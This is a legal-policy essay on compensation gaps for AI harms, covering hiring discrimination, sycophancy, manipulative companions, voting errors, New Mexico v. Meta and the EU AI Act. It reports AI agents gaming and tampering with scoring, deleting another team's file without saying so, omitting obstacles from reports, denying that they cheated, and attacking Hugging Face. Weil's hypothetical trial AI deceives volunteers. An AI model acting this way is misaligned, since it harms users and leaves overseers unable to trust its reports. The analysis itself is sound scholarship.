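On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley's case, and it later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff to close nearly all pending disparate impact complaints by the end of the month.

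The order left private claims alone. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, predicted in May 2025 that federal cases would decline while state agencies and private claimants brought more. *Mobley* fits that prediction, since it has continued without federal help and now relies partly on California law. But it began two years before the order, so it is poor evidence that private lawsuits are replacing federal ones.

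Private lawsuits are unlikely to fully replace EEOC enforcement, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records without waiting for a complaint, while private claimants need lawyers who can afford years of litigation. Lin said in January 2026 that evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

The order did more damage outside employment. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rule against practices with a disparate racial impact at organisations it funds, such as police forces. Private claimants cannot bring these cases instead, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that only the government could enforce such rules.

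### Losses that no claim reaches

Most people never learn that software has scored them. Mobley became suspicious partly because a rejection arrived in the middle of the night. A system that held its emails until morning would have removed that clue. Fortune (2026) reported that AI still makes hiring decisions mostly without applicants' knowledge, despite laws on hiring tools in some states and New York City.

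Applicants suing Eightfold, another hiring platform, are trying to solve this problem without proving discrimination. They argue that its rankings are consumer reports, like credit reports, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act should let them see and dispute the data (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*). Winning would help an applicant correct a false entry in her own file, but she would still need other people's scores to find out whether the tool marks down her whole group.

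European law sometimes allows a discrimination claim without an identified victim. When a director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors, said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, the country's equality body sued although no rejected applicant had come forward. The Court of Justice allowed the case in 2008. But that case relied on the director's public statement. There may be no such statement about a biased AI tool, because its vendor may not even know about the bias.

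Other people know that a tool has rejected them but belong to no legally protected group. Federal age discrimination law does not help a 35-year-old American whom a tool rejects as too young. A shared tool might also reject people for two-column CVs or gaps between jobs, and discrimination law would apply only if the rule harmed a protected group more than others. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary rejection does not usually wrong anyone, but that the same rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts people out of much of the job market.

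Discrimination against people with a particular combination of protected characteristics can also go undetected. Models like those An and colleagues tested, which favour women and mark down Black men, might show little disparity for Black applicants as a whole. Some American courts accept claims based on a combination of race and sex. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016, in a case about a gay man's pension, that age and sexual orientation together could not amount to discrimination if neither did by itself.

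Discrimination law is weakest against small disadvantages that build up across different parts of life. Suppose an employer, a landlord, a bank, an insurer and a phone company each accept people from group B at 95% of group A's rate. All five satisfy the four-fifths rule. But if the decisions are independent, someone from group B is only 77% as likely as someone from group A to be accepted by all five, which is below the rule's 80% threshold. She cannot challenge the five decisions in one claim, because each company is responsible only for its own.

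## Which alignment failures no compensation regime would reach

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers, its users or the public intend. For example, a companion chatbot might make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off, or a coding agent might report a job as finished when it never found the file it needed. Some of these failures injure people, who can then sue, but others would not lead to a successful claim even under the more generous laws that reformers have proposed.

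### Five questions

Five questions help to predict whether a failure can lead to compensation:

1. Is there an identifiable victim?
2. Has the victim suffered a kind of damage that the law recognises?
3. Can the victim trace the damage to the system?
4. Does the victim have a way to find out what happened?
5. Is there a defendant whom a court can reach and who can pay?

For the pedestrian with the broken leg, the answer to all five questions is yes. A single "no" usually ends a claim, and each legal regime relaxes only one or two of the questions. Strict liability alone relaxes none, because it only removes the need to prove carelessness.

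The new European directive makes causation easier to establish through its presumptions, and it makes a defendant easier to reach by allowing claims against importers. The GDPR and the AI LEAD Act, an American bill, both count distress as damage, and the bill also counts distorted behaviour. Illinois's fixed sums go further by removing the need to prove damage. Proportional liability relaxes the requirement to prove causation. Exposure logs would help victims find out that they had been affected, and compulsory insurance would help when a company could not pay.

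A legislature could combine several of these measures, but it would still face the question of who the victim is. Belgium's equality body could sue Feryn without a rejected applicant, but without one there was no lost job to compensate.

The table applies the questions to six failures that researchers or companies documented in 2025 and 2026.

| Failure | Who bears it | Which question fails | Does any claim survive? |
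|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of users | Users, and the people they quarrel with | Recognised damage; finding out | Yes, for a diagnosed illness and sometimes for lost money |
| Companions that seek engagement | Users, especially lonely ones | Recognised damage; cause | Yes, for a diagnosed illness |
| Wrong voting information | Voters who miss a deadline or a required step | Recognised damage, in most cases | In theory, but the sum would be tiny |
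| Agents that cheat or leave out obstacles | Customers, and sometimes third parties | Finding out; often recognised damage | Yes, usually under a contract, if the loss is large enough |
| Slight political slant | The electorate and some candidates | Victim; recognised damage; cause | No, unless the system defames someone |
| Gaming of tests | Everyone who relies on the results | Victim; recognised damage | No, until somebody is injured or pays for a false score |

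### Harms that count once somebody is ill or loses money

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many of them probably used the flattering version.

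A claimant could point to several signs of carelessness. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It had no specific test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

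Most users of a sycophantic model suffer no damage for which they could be compensated. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

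A user who feels surer about a quarrel after talking to a chatbot has not suffered an illness or a financial loss. The person he quarrelled with may lose more than he does. If he never apologises to his sister, for example, she has lost something too, but she took no part in the conversation and will probably never hear about it.

The effects of longer use also look small for any one person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 1,364 participants in which people discussed personal problems with an AI system every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering system rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent no less time with other people. If a court picked one person at random from each group,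 the one with the flattering system would be the less satisfied of the two only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

People who enjoy flattery also have little reason to suspect that it has harmed them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled systems, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who used a popular chatbot with its default settings to work out a hidden rule became more confident without getting closer to the truth. Some users do notice flattery, but *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many of them thought it irritating rather than harmful. European courts can compensate annoyance under the GDPR only if the company has broken a data protection rule, which flattery alone does not do.

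If flattery contributes to a diagnosable illness, as claimants allege in the delusion and suicide cases against OpenAI, the damage is of a recognised kind and the user's family can look for the cause in the chat log. A company facing such claims can make its model less agreeable with everybody, which would also help people with small, uncompensated harms. But it can instead train the model to recognise users in crisis and go on flattering the rest. Either change could reduce the company's liability for illness, and the second may drive away fewer customers.

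Lost money is a less reliable basis for a claim. Suppose a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan and the user quits her job to pursue it. The European directive does not cover her lost salary, and the American economic loss rule would probably defeat a claim in negligence or strict liability. She could sue under her contract, but OpenAI's American consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees. The AI LEAD Act would count her loss as a financial injury if she could prove a defect or carelessness.

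Companion apps raise the same problem of damage and add one of causation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the companion replied with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. General-purpose models can behave similarly. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on a test of dark patterns (designs that steer users against their interests) in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security start-up Gray Swan.

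An evening lost to a clingy chatbot is not damage in law. A year of dependence might lead to depression, but the company can ask whether the user turned to the chatbot because she was already unhappy. The evidence does not rule this out. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot use researchers assigned to participants had no significant effect, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.

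A claimant might do better by pointing to one feature, as K.G.M. did with infinite scroll. A company can test the effect of manipulative goodbyes by switching them off for half its users. Its records might show whether the feature made people use the app compulsively, but the claimant would still have to show that she became ill.

### Losses too small to sue over

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had consultants put voters' questions to seven AI search tools and chatbots. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone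 to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit said it got comparable results from the website. Wilkins (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that a separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates as high as 48%.

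A wrong date may be an alignment failure or an ordinary mistake, but the legal obstacles are the same. A voter who misses the registration deadline because of it is an identifiable victim. She will learn of the error when officials turn her away, and her chat log will show where it came from. She can reasonably answer four of the questions but cannot show damage.

In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. He could show his financial loss with a receipt for the full fare. American law on careless false statements likewise mostly protects people who lose money or suffer physical injury by relying on them. The old English precedent on lost votes does not help much when a bystander gives a voter bad directions, because it concerned an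 official who refused to accept a vote.

Legislators could fix a sum for each lost vote, but few people would claim it. Suppose 100,000 people ask about voting, 5,900 get an answer that could mislead them, and one in twenty of those fails to vote as a result. At $100 each, the company would owe those 295 people $29,500, less than the cost of one contested lawsuit. The company could also argue that the chatbot did not cause the loss if an internet search would have given the voter the same wrong date. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended a search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

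AI agents that cheat at their work produce many more small losses. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios for each model. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The margins of error are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain the gap between the first two models and the last two.

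In one of the scenarios, the victim is someone other than the customer. An agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The European directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so the other team would have no claim under it. If both teams worked for the same company, that company would have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier.

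Customers must also discover that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two of the company's tests, the new models failed more often than an earlier one to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Asking the agent may not reveal the problem. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, most of them would not admit to cheating when asked.

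An agent's misconduct usually leaves evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived its user. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR says that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the collection. A large company can pay for such monitoring, but someone who uses an agent to book holidays will probably read only the agent's summary.

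Most of the known losses are minor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. Its software rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 incidents) as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than a sloppy summary, so minor incidents probably make up an even larger share of all incidents.

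Whether small losses justify a claim depends on how many fall on the same customer. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks go wrong because it cheats, and each costs €20 to fix. A firm that runs 10,000 tasks a day loses €730,000 a year. It can check a sample of the work, and then sue, renegotiate or switch suppliers. A freelancer who runs ten tasks a day loses €730 a year, over about 36 incidents that she may never notice.

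Causation may be easier to prove for agents than for people, because an engineer can run an agent again under different conditions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The fraction from the drug cases is then (70 − 32)/70, or 54%, so if an exposed agent cheated, the exposure more likely than not caused it.

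That result could make it harder to choose a defendant. If one company's agent copies a cheat from another company's agent, and a customer loses money, both agents are but-for causes of the loss. Each developer can blame the other, and perhaps the customer who put the two agents on one team. Nobody will pay an expert to work out who is responsible for a loss of €20.

### No victim in law

In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority tested how four chatbots advised voters before a general election. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases, although polls gave those parties only a little over a third of the seats combined. That is a large slant, and a smaller one would be harder to detect. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers studying chatbots' election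 answers said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

Even if a chatbot's political slant could be measured perfectly, hardly anyone could sue over it. The voters it persuades are hard to identify and usually content with their choice. The candidates it hurts are easier to identify, but they have no general right to equal treatment from a private company. American broadcasters must offer rival candidates equal opportunities to use their stations, but no similar federal rule applies to chatbots. A candidate could sue for defamation if a chatbot invented a criminal record for her, but not if it merely mentioned her opponent first.

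A slant can also arise without anyone intending it. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates, because the tools draw on whatever is online. To award damages, a court would have to define a neutral answer before it could judge how far the chatbot's answer departed from it.

When models game their tests, there is usually no victim. All five models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests cheated, which the institute defines as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules expressly forbade. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the detection software may have missed some cheating. The direct effects were some wasted computing time and a less reliable result.

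The greater danger is to people who rely on such results. If a model gets a better safety score than it deserves, a hospital may buy it, a regulator may inspect it less often, and the public may face a risk that nobody has measured. The hospital could perhaps sue for misrepresentation if the developer knew the score was false and the hospital lost money on the purchase. Patients who have not been harmed could not sue, because *TransUnion* bars federal damages claims based on risk alone.

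Weaker human oversight has the same difficulty. When an agent leaves a failed step out of its report, the person supervising it approves work she would otherwise have questioned. If this happens often and nothing goes visibly wrong, she may check less carefully. Her employer and its customers are then less well protected, but none of them has a legal right to an alert supervisor. Lost public trust is even harder to assign. People who learn that one company's test scores are unreliable may also stop believing an honest competitor's scores, and the competitor's lost sales are pure economic loss.

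The same behaviour can also harm an outsider. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity test's scoring system attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is an identifiable company and could try to recover its losses, while California is suing OpenAI on the public's behalf. If the agents had deceived the scoring system without interfering with anyone else's computers, no outsider would have had a loss to claim for.

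### Weil's proposal to price disasters through small cases

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI failure causes a small injury, courts should add punitive damages for the risk that a similar failure could cause a much larger one. He starts from the problem Shavell described, that a company cannot lose more than it owns. Some AI disasters would bankrupt any developer and its insurers, and the worst would leave no courts to hear the claims. Weil calls such risks uninsurable. The threat of damages after such a disaster does little to prevent it, so he wants companies to pay for the risk beforehand.

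Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly. Instead of reporting the problem to its supervisors, it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their illness. But the case also shows that the system would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might have done far more harm. Weil would make the developer pay for taking that risk.

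A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this would work. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, H the harm it would do, A the most that the company could pay, and n the number of smaller injuries a year that arise from the same kind of failure and lead to successful claims. The extra award in each case would be:

p × (H − A) / n

Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected cost is only $2 million. Weil wants the company to pay the remaining $98 million through punitive damages. If 50 people a year won claims over related injuries, the punitive damages would be about $2 million per case. The company would then have a reason to spend up to $100 million a year on removing the risk, even if the disaster never happened.

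He would assign more of the sum to cases where the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have reduced the risk of a global disaster. When a delivery robot misjudges a kerb and injures a pedestrian, the accident reveals little about that risk, so the case should carry little or no extra award.

American courts would have to change several rules to adopt Weil's proposal. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include most victims of a global disaster. European claimants could not seek punitive damages under the new directive, which provides only for compensation.

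A jury would also have to estimate p. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by factors of a thousand or more, and in the example an error of that size would turn an award of $2 million into $2,000 or $2 billion. A company can hardly plan its precautions around an award that no one can predict to within a factor of a thousand. Weil would presumably reply that charging nothing is also an estimate, and a worse one, which is fair but doesn't make the award any easier to predict.

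The formula also depends on n, the number of related injuries, so it cannot reach failures without victims. If these injuries fall from 50 a year to five, each award has to rise to almost $20 million to keep the company's incentive the same. For an injury worth $200,000, that is nearly a hundred times the compensation, far beyond the Supreme Court's guideline. If there are no injuries, a court has no case in which to make the award, and the company pays nothing however large p and H are.

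Liability can encourage precautions before anyone is injured, because a company that expects to lose such cases will act in advance. So will its insurer, which is one reason Weil would also make developers of dangerous systems carry liability insurance. But there must be a realistic prospect that, before the failure causes a disaster, it will injure somebody who can sue. A company could even reduce that prospect deliberately, by preventing the small accidents that lead to claims while leaving the underlying tendency in place.

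In Weil's clinical trial, the system concealed an obstacle and patients fell ill. In OpenAI's tests, models also left obstacles out of their reports, but nobody was hurt. If the two failures had the same cause, the tests would be just as useful a warning as the trial, but under Weil's proposal only the failure in the trial would cost the developer anything.

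## Which forms of oversight could fill the gap, and how well they work

Public authorities can bring a case on the public's behalf, ban a practice in advance, or make companies test their products and publish the results. New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta is the most complete recent example of the first approach.

### New Mexico v. Meta

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict young people and of failing to protect them from sexual exploitation. A jury first considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the platforms' safety. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided, without a jury, whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public.

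In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The judge's later ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), explains that to count the violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because nobody had properly told them about the risks, or would have stayed away if somebody had. The state did not have to name any of these young people or show that they had become ill.

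In August Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into an abatement fund to reduce it. Of this, $420 million is for treating young people, $90 million is for screening them, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The fund gives no money directly to the children or their families.

### Proving harm to a population

K.G.M. had to persuade a Los Angeles jury that social media had harmed her in particular, whereas New Mexico relied on health statistics. Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils and adjusted for the other influences on mental health that the survey recorded. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health problem, the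 share was 21%.

Together, these figures imply that about 480 of every 1,000 children had a mental health problem, and that social media accounted for 100 of those cases. A court that knew nothing else about one of the 480 would put the probability that social media was responsible at 21%, and the child would lose. All 480 would lose for the same reason, including the 100 with valid claims. The state could succeed on the same evidence because it only had to show that the 100 existed. It didn't have to identify them, since the money goes to clinics and schools.

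Ward's figures can be challenged because a survey taken at one time cannot fully rule out that unhappiness drives teenagers to social media. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively established that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought the experts had looked at the evidence too narrowly. He also relied on long-term studies, experiments in which people gave up social media, doctors' testimony and Meta's own research. According to one internal presentation from 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. He said he would have found the harm highly probable even without the percentages.

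The figures also cover social media as a whole, and New Mexico's teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. Biedscheid held that Meta was still liable because it had contributed substantially to the harm, but he reduced the fund to reflect its market share, much as California's courts divided liability among the makers of DES. He also cut the state's proposed spending plan from 15 years to five, because a longer plan would have paid for harms that do not exist yet.

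KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that Meta argued a public nuisance has to damage something everyone shares, like clean air or water, and that its platforms had not done so. Biedscheid answered with an analogy Meta itself had proposed, of a factory that pollutes its neighbourhood. The platforms were the factory, their content was its product, and the harm to children was the pollution. That harm had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. Teachers described pupils who could not stop checking their phones, and a psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room corridors while waiting for beds.

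Other courts may not accept this reasoning. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it thought public nuisance law should not cover the sale of lawful products. Meta is appealing in New Mexico. Appeals courts usually accept a trial judge's findings of fact but decide questions of law for themselves, so Biedscheid's broad view of a public right may be more vulnerable than Ward's statistics.

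### What the judge refused to order

Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, did not stop the lawsuit. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it avoided suing Meta as a publisher and focused on the design of its products. Biedscheid agreed that the claim concerned design, but he decided that Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech limited the remedies he could order.

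He ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, hide the number of likes by default, and stop sending them most notifications at night and during school hours. Meta must also prevent minors from having romantic or sexual conversations with its AI chatbots. These orders last five years.

The judge refused to order any changes to infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms. He had found that infinite scroll and autoplay helped make the platforms hard to stop using, and that recommending adults and children to each other caused the most serious risk of exploitation. But he thought ordering these changes would probably violate free speech rights and Section 230, because they would affect how Meta presents other people's posts. He also found the state's requests about algorithms too vague to enforce. He did not want to impose rules on Meta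 that its competitors could ignore, and said that regulating the whole industry was a job for legislatures and government agencies.

Calvert (2026), in *Lessons from New Mexico*, objects that states are using nuisance law to make judges redesign services that carry speech. The judge's refusals partly answer that objection. But the 90-hour limit arguably burdens speech more than turning off autoplay would, because a 17-year-old who reaches it can't read or post anything for the rest of the month.

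The orders may also be hard to carry out. Most depend on knowing who is under 18, and a federal privacy law restricts the collection of data from children under 13. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told the Associated Press that companies can verify ages while protecting privacy, "but it is not easy". Biedscheid called the age checks he ordered "far from ideal or sufficient".

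Other states obtained more by negotiation. On 26 August a coalition of 52 attorneys general settled with Meta for up to $18 billion over ten years, according to Schulze (2026), though some reports put the sum at $17 billion. Young users will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, and an independent auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", as OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reported. Biedscheid had refused both algorithm changes and a monitor. A company can agree to changes that a court might have no power to impose, so settlements are especially useful where free speech protections limit the remedies.

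The deal still needed a court's approval when it was announced, and New Mexico and Florida are not part of it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. It does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts. The privacy group EPIC complained that more would be needed to address the data practices behind the harms (EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026)).

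Meta can easily afford these sums. Its profit was about $60 billion in 2025, so the $942 million it owed New Mexico after both phases was less than six days' profit. Its share price barely moved, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Even $18 billion over ten years is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. The product changes may matter more to Meta than the money, because teenagers who spend less time on its platforms see fewer advertisements.

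### Why mental health is an easier case than rights

Ward could estimate social media's effect because New Mexico had for years surveyed pupils about sadness, sleep and suicide. No comparable survey covers manipulation by chatbots, and most people would not know if a chatbot had manipulated them. Hospitals and schools also do not record opinions that people decided not to express. A state suing over manipulation or a chilling effect would first have to produce its own measurements.

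Public nuisance law also requires interference with a right that belongs to everyone. In a standard example quoted by Biedscheid, pollution is a public nuisance if it closes a public beach, but not merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water for their own land. A court could see ten thousand older applicants as more like the landowners, since each lost something of their own rather than something the public shared. The state could reply that unemployment burdens public services, but the effect of a two-point loss on a test score would be hard to trace in welfare spending.

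Election manipulation fits the idea of a public right much better, because everyone shares an interest in a fair election. But the Constitution protects political speech especially strongly, and a judge who would not order changes to Instagram's feed would probably not order changes to how a chatbot discusses candidates. Government lawsuits are also a poor remedy for chilling effects when the government itself is monitoring people, as the unions allege in their case about immigrants' posts.

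A state can sue more directly over discrimination. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. The state could examine how the model treated groups of applicants, which an individual borrower could not easily have done.

### A $25 billion penalty for broken promises

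New Mexico's other case against Meta came closer to punishing harms to rights. The case began with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data without their consent, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled users about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion.

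The penalty is large because of the number of violations. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that the order lists 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years and counts 43,899,725 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion. Mathew cut the rate to about $570. Meta objected that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm.

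That objection would normally defeat a private claim for damages. The main advantage of a public penalty is that it avoids the objection, but this also makes the right amount hard to determine. Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and the state had asked for at least $35 billion, while 46 other states settled for a combined $459 million. Constitutional limits on excessive fines will probably be central to Meta's appeal, which Torrez said could take three or four years.

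The law punished Meta for what it said about its platforms, so a company that had allowed the same misinformation without making any promises might not have had to pay. This approach would work against a chatbot company that advertised its model as politically neutral while knowing it was not, but it gives other companies a reason to say less about what their models do. The money will go to school construction and other public projects, not to the people whose data was misused.

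### States and the FTC turn to AI companies

States are now using similar powers against AI developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Florida and eight other states had already filed cases. None of these cases appears to have reached trial, so they show that states are willing to sue but offer little evidence yet that states can win.

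California's case matters most for alignment failures. The state can argue that the way OpenAI built and tested its agents endangered everyone, while a lawsuit by Hugging Face would mainly concern its own losses. California's unfair competition law, a common basis for such lawsuits, lets the attorney general seek penalties without showing that anyone lost money. But the state sued after a break-in, and it might never have learned of agents that merely deceived a test inside OpenAI.

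The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can demand information before anything has visibly gone wrong. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency has not established that either company broke the law.

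The FTC's rules suit small losses better than most private law. Under its 1980 policy on unfair practices, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. About 35 million customers were eligible for refunds of up to $51 each, and many received them without filing a claim. The million customers hurried by a fake countdown clock are in much the same position, and the FTC could recover their €20 losses without any of them spending eight hours on a lawsuit.

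Under the same policy, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the policy is less useful for dealing with flattering chatbots or frightened employees. The FTC also polices commerce, so most political persuasion is outside its reach. Its priorities change with the government, too. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, a company whose AI wrote product reviews, because the new leadership thought the order burdened AI innovation.

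### The EU AI Act

Biedscheid left industry-wide rules to legislatures, and the European Union already has some. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without first identifying a victim.

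The "significant harm" threshold makes it uncertain whether the ban covers diffuse manipulation. A customer who overpays by €20 has not suffered significant harm, but the Act also refers to harm to a group, and a million such customers have together lost €20 million. The European Commission's guidelines say that the scale of the harm and its cumulative effects count, and that the harm can be financial or psychological. An authority could make a reasonable case against the countdown clocks. It would struggle more with a chatbot that slightly shifted political opinions, because it would have to identify the significant harm those new opinions had caused.

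Krook accepts that the Act covers harms that build up over time but doubts it will prevent a chatbot from gradually worsening a user's state of mind. The Act's other main protection for chatbot users is a duty to tell them they are dealing with AI. Krook argues that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is AI, and cites evidence that this disclosure can even increase their trust.

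The Act does less about chilling effects. It bans most software that infers employees' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from written text, so an employer may still be able to use it on messages about a union, subject to data protection and labour law. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

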